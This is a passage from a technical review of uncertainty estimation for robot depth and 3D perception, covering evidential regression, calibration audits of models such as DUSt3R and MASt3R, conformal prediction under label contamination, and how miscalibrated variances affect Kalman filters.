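A robot can also compare predictions over time. *UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) summarises each predicted depth map as a set of 3D Gaussians and measures how far they lie from the matching Gaussians in earlier frames. This takes one network pass per image. On 100 indoor sequences unlike the training data, combining this measure with a variance head reduced calibration error by 24% to 28% compared with an ensemble, while using 3% of the ensemble's energy. The method assumes a static scene and known camera positions. Sudhakar and colleagues warn that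 it can miss consistently biased predictions. If the network placed a glass door at the same wrong position in every frame, for example, the method would find no disagreement between frames.

### One network that predicts its own evidence

Evidential regression tries to provide both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. Amini and colleagues assume that each label comes from a Gaussian whose mean μ and variance σ² are themselves uncertain. The network describes that uncertainty with four outputs, m, κ, α and β (the last two unrelated to their earlier uses):

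$$\mu \sim N\!\left(m,\frac{\sigma^2}{\kappa}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \text{Inverse-Gamma}(\alpha,\beta).$$

Together these form a normal-inverse-gamma distribution. Roughly, κ is the number of imaginary observations that support the mean, and 2α is the number that support the variance.

Training needs the probability of a label given the four outputs, which takes two steps. For a known σ², the label varies because of the noise and because of the uncertain mean, so it follows a Gaussian with variance σ²(1 + 1/κ). Averaging over the possible values of σ² then gives a Student-t distribution centred on m, with

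$$\text{scale}^2 = \frac{\beta(1+\kappa)}{\kappa\alpha}, \qquad \nu = 2\alpha .$$

The loss is the NLL of this distribution plus a penalty on evidence where the prediction is wrong:

$$c\,|y-m|\,(2\kappa+\alpha).$$

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the aleatoric variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance is the same quantity divided by κ.

Amini and colleagues reported that their method had a calibration error of 0.033 for depth on NYUv2, compared with 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for Monte Carlo dropout. Its predicted uncertainty also rose on outdoor images, about as clearly as the other methods' did. They acknowledge that c needs tuning, since the estimates are overconfident at c = 0 and too wide when c is large.

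A Student-t likelihood should give some protection against wrong training labels, but the penalty weakens that protection. The penalty pushes κ down with a strength of 2c|y − m|, which has no upper limit, and a lower κ raises the epistemic variance. This may be why the evidential network's error estimates broke down at 10% outliers in the 2022 benchmark.

### The data don't determine the split

The Student-t likelihood depends on β and κ only through the scale. Many combinations of the two give the same scale and therefore fit the labels equally well. The table shows three such combinations for α = 2.

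| κ | β | Student-t scale | Aleatoric standard deviation | Epistemic standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.52 | 3 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 17.8 | 3 | 4.2 | 0.4 |

The sum of the two variances is 18 in every row. The labels can determine this total, but not how it divides between noise and ignorance. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) raise this objection in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* and show that the penalty doesn't resolve it. With the scale held fixed, the penalty is lower for a smaller κ, whatever the data.

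They then examined why the method seems to work anyway. They trained 50 networks on the cubic curve and found that large residuals in the first few epochs drove κ down quickly. As the fit improved, this effect weakened and κ changed more slowly. Its final value therefore mostly reflects how fast the network learned each part of the curve. The predicted aleatoric standard deviation peaked at about 0.7, although the true value was 3 everywhere. The Student-t scale was close to 3, as in the first row of the table.

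Meinert and colleagues also repeated the depth experiment with the original code. The supposed epistemic uncertainty was almost the same as the Student-t scale, which they regard as a measure of noise. A network trained on the ordinary Gaussian NLL had well-calibrated standard deviations after 26,000 training steps. By 45,000 steps the calibration was worse, but the standard deviations separated indoor from outdoor images better. Meinert and colleagues can only speculate about the reason, but the result shows that a variance head may respond strongly to a new environment even though its loss doesn't require it to.

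They still consider evidential regression a useful heuristic when a high uncertainty estimate only has to trigger a fallback, such as human supervision. Their objection matters more if a system uses the estimate as a variance.

### A region where training stalls

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression*, identify a separate problem. To keep α above 1, the network computes it from an unrestricted output o:

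$$\alpha = 1+\log(1+e^{o}), \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{do} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-o}} .$$

At o = −10, both α − 1 and this derivative are about 0.00005. Dividing by α − 1 makes the predicted variances very large, and the gradient that could correct o is almost zero.

The repair adds a multiple of −|y − m| log(e^{α−1} − 1) to the loss. The logarithm simplifies to o, so the gradient is proportional to the residual and doesn't vanish. But the new term raises α most where the error is largest, while the original penalty does the opposite. A user must therefore balance two competing terms, and a wrong label affects both.

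When Ye and colleagues deliberately started the network in the stalled region on NYUv2, the repair reduced the calibration error from 0.226 to 0.024. From an ordinary start, it reduced the error from 0.137 to 0.029. The first comparison confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often networks enter that region on their own. In the second, the unrepaired method had about four times the error that Amini and colleagues had reported on the same data set, so other training details evidently matter a lot.

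### Evidential uncertainty for 3D points

The approach is still in use. MASt3R is a network that takes two photographs and predicts a 3D point for every pixel, along with a confidence score that has no probabilistic meaning. In *Trust It or Not*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add an evidential output to it and call the result Trust3R. A matrix replaces β, so the training likelihood becomes a three-dimensional Student-t distribution. They also add a component that makes small corrections to the predicted points, and they keep the original network frozen.

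The table gives the sparsification error, AUSE, where lower is better.

| Method | ScanNet++ (indoor) | TUM RGB-D (indoor) | KITTI (outdoor) | Time per image pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASt3R's own confidence | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.518 | 49 ms |
| Gaussian variance head | 0.072 | 0.025 | 0.465 | 70 ms |
| Trust3R | 0.044 | 0.018 | 0.443 | 81 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 16 passes | 0.099 | 0.037 | 0.682 | 1,226 ms |
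| Ensemble of five | 0.038 | 0.021 | 0.216 | 317 ms |

On ScanNet++, Trust3R's AUSE is 41% lower than that of MASt3R's confidence. On KITTI, which Zhu and colleagues describe as outside the training domain, it is 14% lower than that of MASt3R's confidence and only 5% lower than the variance head's. The ensemble's AUSE on KITTI is less than half of Trust3R's. Trust3R therefore loses most of its advantage where the inputs are least familiar, although it needs only a single pass and runs four times as fast as the ensemble.

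The evidential output may not account for the whole gain, because in a separate comparison on ScanNet++, the corrections to the points lowered AUSE from 0.089 to 0.051. Meinert and colleagues' objection also applies to Trust3R, since the three-dimensional likelihood has the same ambiguity between κ and the matrix. Trust3R's penalty uses the squared error, so a wrong label affects κ even more than in the original method.

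The ranking scores also leave out errors in overall position, orientation and scale, because Zhu and colleagues shift, rotate and rescale the predicted points to fit the true ones before scoring each image. A scene predicted at twice its true size would therefore count as correct. In a test on transparent and reflective objects, Trust3R's uncertainty identified the annotated regions near their boundaries with an AUROC of 0.479, compared with 0.452 for MASt3R's confidence. Both scores are below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, although Zhu and colleagues present the result as an improvement.

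### Comparisons on depth estimation

In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (2025), Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich compared five methods of estimating uncertainty on DepthAnythingV2, a large depth network pretrained on millions of images. They fine-tuned the network separately on each of four data sets. A pixel counts as inaccurate if its predicted depth is wrong by a factor of 1.25 or more, and as uncertain if its estimated uncertainty is above the image's median. The table gives the percentage of inaccurate pixels that each method marked as uncertain, for the smallest version of the network. Random marking would give 50%.

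| Method | Rooms (NYUv2) | Streets (Cityscapes) | Aerial images (UseGeo) | Time per image, NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian NLL | 85 | 71 | 24 | 13 ms |
| Sub-ensemble, ten output heads | 70 | 65 | 47 | 37 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 69 | 53 | 67 | 128 ms |
| Flipped copies of the image | 60 | 42 | 65 | 40 ms |
| Learned confidence | 37 | 62 | 48 | 13 ms |

The Gaussian variance head was the best method on rooms and streets and added almost no computation, but on aerial images it was much worse than chance. Landgraf and colleagues attribute this to the large depths, which produced high loss values, and they didn't adjust any settings to compensate. Expressing depth in larger units would only add a constant to the NLL at its optimum, so the cause is probably the optimisation. Dividing the labels by a typical depth might fix it.

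The fourth data set, HOPE, tests shift most directly, because its training images are synthetic and its test images are photographs of household objects. The Gaussian head was again the best method in almost every comparison, but it marked at most 62% of the inaccurate pixels, whereas the largest network had marked 91% on familiar kinds of rooms.

Hornauer and colleagues reach a different ranking on KITTI with a method that needs no retraining. It predicts depth for an image and its mirror image, flips the second prediction back, and squares the difference at each pixel. It then computes the gradient of this squared difference with respect to the network's internal features, and treats large gradients as a sign of uncertainty. For networks trained on video from one camera, its AUSE based on root mean square error was 0.53, compared with 2.56 for the likelihood method, 2.61 for dropout and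 3.99 for an ensemble. Removing the pixels that the ensemble marked as uncertain was worse than removing pixels at random.

The training signal probably explains much of the conflict. Landgraf and colleagues trained their networks with depth labels. Hornauer and colleagues' video-trained networks learned by predicting how one frame should look from another, so their likelihood described errors in colour rather than depth. The members of an ensemble can also predict the same wrong depth if it reproduces the next frame well.

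The gradient score can rank pixels within an image but isn't designed to flag a whole image as unfamiliar. The method rescales each gradient map to run from 0 to 1, so even the least familiar image contains a pixel with a score of 0. The score also doesn't give an error in metres.

The choice of output distribution seems to matter less than these differences. Bergkvist, Rydell and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic Monocular Depth Estimation with Uncertainty Modeling*, trained Gaussian, log-normal and evidential networks for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full frames. All three performed similarly, and their ranking depended on how the researchers encoded the camera's signal.

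### Deliberate perturbations

Amini and colleagues attacked images with the fast gradient sign method and found that evidential uncertainty rose along with the depth error. They make clear that they weren't proposing this as a defence. The attack wasn't designed to keep the uncertainty low, and an attacker who knows the network can add that objective.

Let g be the gradient of the predicted depth at one pixel with respect to the image, and h the gradient of its log variance. A small change δ to the image moves these outputs by about g·δ and h·δ. The attacker removes from g its component along h:

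$$\delta \propto g - \frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h .$$

This change still shifts the predicted depth, unless g and h are parallel, but leaves the variance almost unchanged. A colour image of 160 by 128 pixels has 61,440 input values, and holding one variance fixed rules out only one direction of change. For an ensemble of five, holding all five variances and the disagreement fixed rules out nine directions.

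## How accurate are the uncertainties of current perception models, and can they be corrected?

Networks such as MASt3R, DUSt3R and VGGT reconstruct a scene in 3D from ordinary photographs in one pass. They also predict a confidence for each pixel, which other programs use to discard or down-weight unreliable points. The confidence serves as a weight in the training loss, but a short calculation converts it into an expected error. On new data, these expected errors are usually too small, typically by a factor of more than two. A simple correction makes them roughly the right size on average over a dataset, but often not in an individual scene.

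### What the confidence means

Let e be the distance between the predicted and the labelled 3D point, and C the confidence. DUSt3R and its successors minimise the sum over all pixels of

$$L = C\,e - \alpha \log C ,$$

where α is a fixed positive constant. The first term makes high confidence costly where the error is large, and the second rewards high confidence everywhere.

Pixels that the network can't tell apart share one confidence. If their average error is ē, the derivative of their average loss with respect to C is ē − α/C, so the best confidence is α/ē. Turning this around gives the predicted error s:

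$$s = \frac{\alpha}{C} = \bar e .$$

Substituting s into the loss and dividing by α shows the link to maximum likelihood:

$$\frac{L}{\alpha} = \frac{e}{s} + \log s - \log\alpha .$$

The first two terms are the NLL of an exponential distribution with mean s, and the third is a constant. Training on the confidence loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation for error distances that follow an exponential distribution.

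However, the loss determines only the mean of that distribution. Suppose the distances instead follow a gamma distribution with mean s and a shape k, which is the exponential distribution when k = 1. The part of its NLL that depends on s is

$$k\left(\frac{e}{s} + \log s\right),$$

so the best s is the same for every k. The tails differ a lot, as the table shows. It gives the radius around the predicted point that contains 90% or 99% of the true points, in multiples of the mean error.

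| Shape k | 90% radius | 99% radius |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.77 | 2.80 |
| 1 (exponential) | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| 0.5 | 2.71 | 6.63 |

With a shape of 3, the density in space falls exponentially with distance from the predicted point. The loss does not favour any one row over the others as a description of the errors around a given s.

The average is also sensitive to outliers. If 95% of a group's errors are 1 cm and 5% are 1 m, the mean is 5.95 cm, almost six times the ordinary error. Wrong training labels that the network can't recognise should therefore make it underconfident on ordinary pixels, as they do with a variance head.

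This inflation is limited because the networks compute C as 1 + eˣ from an unrestricted output x. C therefore always exceeds 1 and s never reaches α, so the networks cannot represent an average error larger than α.

### An audit of seven models

*A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) converted the confidences of seven released models in this way, without changing the models' weights, and compared them with the actual errors. The test covered 13 datasets of indoor, outdoor, moving and synthetic scenes. It included 168 combinations of model, dataset and output head, and about 28 billion pixels.

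The confidence ranks errors moderately well. Within an image, the median Spearman correlation between predicted and actual error was 0.43, and 166 of the 168 combinations reached 0.10, the low threshold that Deng and colleagues required. In half of the combinations, the correlation was negative on more than 8% of the images, so larger predicted errors tended to go with smaller actual ones on those images.

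The sizes of the predicted errors were much less accurate. The median combination was off by a factor of 2.4, or 2.8 for the five models that learned from ground truth. Deng and colleagues also sorted pixels into 14 bins by confidence and averaged the ratio of actual to predicted error in each. For those five models, 1,224 bins failed the test, all because the predicted errors were too small.

| Model | Typical factor off | Error / prediction, least to most confident bin | Coverage at nominal 90% |
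|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 1.78 | 1.26 to 3.22 | 71% |
| MonST3R | 2.54 | 1.67 to 3.19 | 50% |
| MASt3R | 5.65 | 2.14 to 15.24 | 29% |
| CUT3R | 3.39 | 1.99 to 7.62 | 40% |
| St4RTrack | 3.00 | 2.31 to 6.08 | 40% |
| StreamVGGT | 1.11 | 1.26 to 1.01 | 90% |
| VGGT | 1.90 | 0.69 to 3.67 | not reported |

In the first five rows, the overconfidence is worst where the models are most confident. A program that keeps only high-confidence points will keep the most accurate ones, but these are also the points whose errors the models underestimate by the largest factor.

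The table scores StreamVGGT against the output of the network it was trained to match. Against ground truth, it was also overconfident, by a factor of 2.2. Deng and colleagues couldn't find the value of α used to train VGGT, so they assumed the default. A wrong α multiplies every predicted error by the same number, so VGGT's typical factor could be an artefact, and they leave out its coverage. VGGT's ranking doesn't depend on α. The roughly fivefold rise in the ratio from the least to the most confident bin doesn't either, so VGGT's confidence would be miscalibrated at any α.

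Even a well-calibrated confidence would leave part of the output without an error estimate. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) notes that models in this family provide no uncertainty for camera positions and orientations.

Other designs also give inaccurate uncertainties. Marigold, a depth model, generates several possible depth maps, and the spread of ten of them serves as its uncertainty. Its nominal 90% intervals contained the true depth for only 17% to 41% of pixels, depending on the dataset. UniDepth v2, which learns to predict its own error directly, overestimated that error, predicting values 3 to 34 times the actual ones.

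### Why the predicted errors are too small

Incomplete training would be a simple explanation, because a confidence that hasn't reached the optimum of the loss needn't equal α/ē. To test this on DUSt3R, Deng and colleagues first trained a new confidence output on top of the frozen network, using two of DUSt3R's original training datasets. The new confidence was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on others.

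Deng and colleagues then resumed training the released model on one of its original datasets, CO3Dv2. The error started at 2.79 times the prediction, fell to 1.10 times after about 300 updates, and stayed between 0.91 and 1.12 times for ten more passes through the data. Training therefore reaches the optimum of the loss quickly, but only for the data currently being used, so longer training wouldn't help on new scenes. The result also suggests that a few hundred updates on labelled scenes from the place where the system will work could correct the uncertainties, though they didn't try this on an entirely new kind of scene.

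The same gap appears between seen and unseen scenes of a single dataset. For St4RTrack, the ratio was 0.98 on training scenes and 6.05 on the others. The difference looks much like the overfitting that makes variance heads overconfident.

Part of the gap comes from how training measures the error. Five of the models rescale each set of predicted points to a standard size before computing the loss, so the loss ignores errors in the overall size of a scene. MASt3R and CUT3R do this only on datasets without a known metric scale. The audit counted size errors for these two models on every dataset. On datasets where training had ignored size, CUT3R's overconfidence was about five times as large as on the others, and MASt3R's was 2.5 times as large. Size errors matter to a user who needs distances in metres, but training on these datasets didn't teach the models to account for them in their confidence.

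The audit measures miscalibration but doesn't show whether outliers cause it, because Deng and colleagues did not add wrong labels to the training data and could not vary the contamination rate. Errors in the test labels explain little of the miscalibration, since DUSt3R was just as overconfident on synthetic scenes with exact ground truth.

The predicted errors are too small even for ordinary pixels. The factor of 2.4 is an average, so a few gross errors in the predictions could in principle produce it. For example, the average ratio would be 2.4 if 98% of errors averaged the predicted size and the other 2% averaged 71 times the predicted size. But a nominal 90% interval would then still cover about 88% of pixels, and the median coverage in the audit was 57%. At a nominal 10%, no model that learned from ground truth covered more than 3%. Wrong labels that the network cannot recognise should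 have the opposite effect, making the predicted errors too large for ordinary pixels, unless the network has memorised those labels.

If the errors followed an exponential distribution with a mean 2.4 times the prediction, coverage at the nominal 90% level would be 62%. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from predicting errors that are too small, and comparatively little from the shape of the tail.

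### Corrections that use labels

Multiplying every predicted error by one constant is the simplest repair. It can make the average ratio equal to 1 but leaves the trend across confidence levels in place. Deng and colleagues' alternative adds a second constant, which is the exponent of a power law:

$$s' = \frac{\alpha A}{C^{\,b}} .$$

Setting A = 1 and b = 1 gives the original conversion. On logarithmic axes, A shifts the line that relates predicted to actual error, and b changes its slope. If b is positive, the ranking of pixels doesn't change.

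For MASt3R, the median fit across datasets has A ≈ 2.0 and b = 0.38. The correction multiplies the predicted error by about 8 at a confidence of 10 and by about 35 at a confidence of 100. For DUSt3R, the factors are 2.0 and 3.3.

The table shows the median results for each correction over the 168 combinations. Deng and colleagues fitted each correction on half of a dataset's scenes and tested it on the other half, except in the last row. The last column gives the share of test scenes whose own coverage was within five percentage points of 90%.

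| Correction | Factor off | Error / prediction, least and most confident bins | Coverage at nominal 90% | Scenes within five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 | 1.48, 3.60 | 57% | 0% |
| One constant per model and dataset | 1.14 | 0.59, 1.47 | 90% | 26% |
| Power law per model and dataset | 1.11 | 1.03, 0.92 | 91% | 33% |
| One constant per scene, fitted on that scene | 1.00 | 0.69, 1.42 | 91% | 87% |

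A single constant gives correct coverage on average, but it overstates the error where confidence is low and understates it where confidence is high. The power law removes most of this bias, so it is the better choice whenever a program uses the predicted errors to weight points relative to each other.

These results depend on having labelled scenes from the same dataset. To imitate a new environment, Deng and colleagues took the median constants from twelve datasets and applied them to the thirteenth. The median combination was then off by a factor of 1.35, compared with 1.46 for a single constant chosen the same way. The correction helped in 74% of combinations, but MASt3R was still off by a factor of 2.2, and StreamVGGT, which hardly needed correcting, got slightly worse. Refitting on a few scenes from the new dataset worked better than using constants from the other twelve, reducing the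 typical factor to between 1.06 and 1.18 for every model.

The main weakness is calibration within individual scenes. Even after the power law, two-thirds of the test scenes missed the nominal coverage by more than five points, because the same confidence goes with larger errors in some scenes than in others. Fitting a separate constant for each scene corrects most of this, but it requires ground truth from that scene, which a robot won't have. Deng and colleagues also tried four published methods that give more weight to calibration frames resembling the current one. None of them brought more scenes within five points of nominal coverage, so similar confidence maps evidently don't imply similar errors.

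### Calibrating depth without labels

A second camera can partly replace the labels used for calibration. *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels* (Kim and Huang, 2026) studies depth networks that learn by predicting one view of a scene from another, so the training loss does not force the predicted uncertainty to match the depth error. On the KITTI driving dataset, the typical error of one such network, MonoProb, was 1.94 times as large as its predicted uncertainty implied.

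Kim and Huang compute a second depth, d, from pairs of images taken side by side, using a classical matching algorithm. They compare it with the network's depth μ and multiply every predicted σ by

$$c = \frac{1}{0.6745}\;\text{median}\!\left(\frac{|\mu-d|}{\sigma}\right).$$

The number 0.6745 is the median absolute error of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. For MonoProb, c was 2.26, and the corresponding constant from lidar ground truth was 2.15. On separate test images, the ratio of error to prediction fell from 1.94 to 0.96. The two constants agreed to within 8% for 16 of 17 uncertainty estimates from different networks. After c is measured once, the network again needs only a single image.

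Using the median makes the constant fairly resistant to bad stereo matches. If 10% of the stereo depths are wildly wrong, c rises by about 13%, however large the mistakes, and at 30% it rises by 58%. On the contaminated sample from earlier, a constant based on squared residuals would more than triple. Because c is based on the median, it also describes typical errors and barely reflects rare large ones.

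The method also needs stereo depths that are clearly more accurate than the network's. If the stereo errors were as large as the network's and independent of them, c would be too large by a factor of about 1.4. The agreement was weaker on two other driving datasets. Kim and Huang suspect that inaccurate stereo depths weakened it on one of them, DrivingStereo, because the matching algorithm makes three times as many errors there as on KITTI. The test also rescales each predicted depth map to match the median true depth, so it doesn't measure errors in overall scale.

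A single constant such as c doesn't change the trend across pixels. When MonoProb's σ rises tenfold, the actual error rises only 5.5-fold. At the nearest distances, errors were initially about three times as large as predicted, and the correction that worked for the middle distances was too small.

To fix this, Kim and Huang retrain the uncertainty to predict where the network's depth disagrees with that of a second network with a different architecture, and then apply the constant. On KITTI, this reduced the remaining calibration errors, across both uncertainty levels and distances, to about a quarter of their size with the constant alone. The ratio at the nearest distances became 0.96. But as with ensembles, disagreement can't reveal a mistake that both networks share. The ranking of pixels also got slightly worse on the three other networks they tried.

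### Split conformal prediction

The corrections so far adjust the size of the predicted errors and then rely on some distribution to turn them into intervals. Split conformal prediction skips the distribution and chooses the interval width by counting errors. For a target coverage of 1 − a, it works as follows:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on.
2. Compute a score for each, such as |y − μ|/σ, the residual divided by the predicted standard deviation.
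3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new input, report the interval μ ± qσ.

The guarantee assumes that the new example comes from the same process as the calibration examples. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the combined ordering, so it falls at or below q with probability at least 1 − a. This holds even if the errors aren't Gaussian and the predicted σ is badly wrong, though a poor σ makes the intervals wider than necessary.

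With 1,000 scores and a target of 90%, q is the 901st smallest score. If every label is good and the network's σ is exactly right for Gaussian errors, q is about 1.65. If 50 of the scores (5%) are replaced with gross errors larger than all the rest, q becomes the 901st of only 950 good scores, which is about 1.94. The interval is then 18% wider and covers 94.7% of clean data.

Gross errors of 10 and 10,000 standard deviations have the same effect, because only their ranks matter. Rescaling σ by the root mean square of the same scores would multiply it by 2.4 in the first case and by more than 2,000 in the second. The protection from using ranks ends abruptly, though, as the next table shows.

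| Calibration scores | Cutoff q | Coverage of clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 good | 1.65 | 90.0% |
| 950 good, 50 very large | 1.94 | 94.7% |
| 950 good, 50 near zero | 1.62 | 89.5% |
| 901 good, 99 very large | about 3.3 | 99.9% |
| 900 good, 100 very large | a gross error | 100% |

With the hundredth gross error, q jumps from the largest good score to the smallest bad one, and the interval can become uselessly wide. The breakdown point of the cutoff is therefore a, the share of errors that the interval may miss. This is inconvenient for safety, because a stricter target leaves less room for bad labels. At a target of 99%, ten gross errors in 1,000 scores are enough to cause the jump, so the 5% contamination in the example would exceed the breakdown point.

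Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, give the general range. If a fraction η of a large calibration set is contaminated, with η below a, the coverage of clean data lies between

$$\frac{1-a-\eta}{1-\eta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-a}{1-\eta} ,$$

whatever the bad data look like. With η = 0.05 and a = 0.1 these are the 89.5% and 94.7% in the table. In this worst case, low coverage is a much smaller danger than excess width.

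### When contaminated calibration data give too little coverage

Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, explain which way the coverage moves. Let F(q) be the share of clean scores below the cutoff and G(q) the share of contaminated ones. The method makes the overall share, (1 − η)F(q) + ηG(q), approximately equal to 1 − a. Rearranging gives

$$F(q) \approx 1-a+\eta\,\big(F(q)-G(q)\big) .$$

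Coverage of clean data is too high if bad labels tend to produce larger scores than good ones, and too low if they tend to produce smaller scores. Clarkson and colleagues checked this with a linear model and 20% contamination. Coverage rose from below 90% to above it as the spread of the contaminating noise passed that of the ordinary noise.

The intervals keep covering clean data at any contamination rate, which has been described as built-in robustness to large outliers. Above the breakdown point, however, they maintain this coverage only by widening until they reach the outliers.

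Bad labels usually produce larger scores. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves that coverage stays at or above the target under several conditions, for example when symmetric noise is added to symmetric, single-peaked labels. The experiments used photographs that about 50 people had classified. A single annotator disagreed with the majority on roughly 5% of the images. Calibrating on that annotator's labels gave 93% coverage of the majority labels, against a target of 90%.

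Noise in the calibration labels can make prediction intervals considerably wider even without gross errors. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* reports experiments on predicting age from medical images, in which every calibration label received Gaussian noise with a fifth of the labels' standard deviation. Coverage rose from 90% to 96% on chest X-rays, with intervals 64% longer, and to 94% on hand scans, with intervals 42% longer.

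But Einbinder and colleagues also found that coverage fell below the target when all the noise in the training and calibration labels pushed in one direction, and when errors pulled labels towards the average. It also fell below the target for class labels when annotators tended to mistake the rarest class for the most common one, which the researchers say isn't unusual in medicine. When the network had trained on clean labels, one-directional noise in the calibration labels did not lower coverage, so the earlier drop came from the noise's effect on the network's predictions. More generally, they prove that for any label noise, some way of scoring errors makes coverage worse.

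A similar problem can arise in perception if annotators save time by accepting the network's proposed boxes unless they look clearly wrong. Many calibration residuals are then zero, whatever the true error. If this makes 5% of the scores zero, coverage drops only to 89.5%, but at 50% it drops to 80%. Labels copied from the network lower the scores, unlike sensor faults such as the Kinect's holes, which raise them.

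### Correcting for contaminated calibration data

Guarding against low coverage requires only a small adjustment if an upper limit on η is known. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result that replaces a with a(1 − η). In the example, this means aiming for 90.5% coverage instead of 90%.

Removing the excess width is riskier than keeping it. Aiming for coverage of (1 − a)(1 − η), or 85.5%, restores exactly 90% coverage of clean data if all the bad scores lie beyond the cutoff, but coverage is only 85.5% if the supposedly bad labels are actually fine. A user who can't inspect the labels would do better to accept the wider interval.

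More precise corrections require a model of the label errors. Clarkson and colleagues developed such a correction for classification, called contamination-robust conformal prediction. It assumes that the probability of each kind of mislabelling is known and, given the true class, doesn't depend on the image. The scores of images labelled "cat" are then a known mixture of the scores of real cats, dogs and so on. The method solves the resulting equations for the distribution of scores under correct labels and chooses the cutoff from that distribution.

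In simulations with five classes, Clarkson and colleagues replaced 20% of the labels with a random class. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered between 95% and 99% of the clean labels, and the corrected version covered about 92%. For one neural network, the correction reduced the average number of classes in the prediction from 2.7 to 1.5. Clarkson and colleagues admit that knowing the noise level isn't very realistic, though an upper limit may be enough. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2024) relaxes this requirement by estimating unknown parameters of the noise model, again for classification.

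The medical imaging method mentioned above applies the same idea to regression. It assumes that each label is the true value plus independent noise from a known distribution, and uses this to estimate the coverage of clean labels from noisy ones. With the correct noise level, coverage on the chest X-rays was 90.6%, and the intervals were 16% longer than with clean calibration labels, instead of 64%. When the assumed noise was a quarter too large, coverage fell to 88.5%. These experiments added Gaussian noise to every label. Sensor holes and boxes around the wrong object don't fit that model, because the size of the error depends on the scene.

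### An average guarantee

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all inputs. Suppose the gross errors in the worked example, which affect 5% of pixels, come from object edges like the door frame and will recur in use. Overall coverage is still the guaranteed 90%, but the interval covers 94.7% of ordinary pixels and none of the edge pixels, so the guarantee doesn't help a robot that collides only with edges.

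Using a separate cutoff for each group can help if the groups are recognisable and each has enough calibration data. For example, an edge detector could select the edge pixels. The audit of 3D models shows the limits of this approach, since the confidences didn't reveal the differences between scenes.

A large number of calibration examples can also be misleading. A thousand pixels from one photograph share a camera, a room and a lighting condition, so they provide little evidence about other rooms. Deng and colleagues therefore resampled whole scenes when they estimated the precision of their results. For a system that must work in new places, the effective sample size is closer to the number of places in the calibration set than to the number of pixels.

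The guarantee also fails when conditions change, because the new score is no longer equally likely to take every rank. When Kim and Huang reused MonoProb's KITTI constant on nuScenes, another driving dataset, the typical error was 1.4 times the predicted size. If the errors were Gaussian, an interval that covered 90% of cases on KITTI would cover about 76% on nuScenes.

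## What does a wrong variance do to the system that uses it?

A robot usually passes each predicted depth or box to a filter, which combines it with earlier predictions and uses the stated variance to weight it. If the variance is too small, the filter follows poor measurements too closely and reports far smaller errors than it actually makes. If the variance is too large, the filter nearly ignores good measurements and accepts gross errors. Robust filters limit the damage from gross errors, but many still measure error relative to the stated variance, so a wrong variance affects them too.

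### How a Kalman filter weights a measurement

The Kalman filter dates from about 1960 and remains the standard tool for this job. Suppose it tracks the distance to a parked car. It holds an estimate x with variance P, and receives a measurement y with stated variance R. It then computes

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + K(y-x), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)P .$$

The gain K lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. The difference y − x, called the innovation, doesn't appear in the formula for the new variance, so the filter computes the same variance whether or not the measurement agreed with its estimate.

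The reported variance is correct only if P and R are. If the measurement's true variance is R*, the real error variance after the update is

$$(1-K)^2 P + K^2 R^{*} .$$

The table applies this to a prior variance of 1 m². All other figures except the gain are standard deviations in metres.

| Stated deviation | True deviation | Gain | Reported error | Real error | Real error if stated correctly |
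|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

In the first row, the network understates its error by a factor of 2.4, the median that Deng and colleagues measured for 3D reconstruction models. The measurement reduces the filter's actual error only from 1 m to 0.98 m, but the filter's reported error is less than half that. An update makes the estimate worse than no update once R* exceeds P + 2R, which here means a true standard deviation above 1.22 m.

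More measurements correct the estimate, but the reported error is still too small. After ten measurements of the parked car with independent errors, the filter reports an error of 0.16 m, while the real error is 0.37 m. The real error is close to the best possible 0.35 m because the filter overweights every measurement by the same factor.

Errors in successive video frames are often far from independent, though. If all ten measurements share the same error, the filter's real error is 1.17 m, but it still reports 0.16 m. Correcting each frame's deviation to the true 1.2 m wouldn't solve this, because the filter would then report 0.35 m while its real error was 1.06 m.

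The second row shows the effect of an inflated variance. The stated standard deviation is six times too large, slightly less than the inflation that sensor holes caused in the earlier wall example. The filter gives almost no weight to a good measurement, so it needs twelve of them to reach the accuracy that correct weighting gets from one, which takes over a second at ten frames per second.

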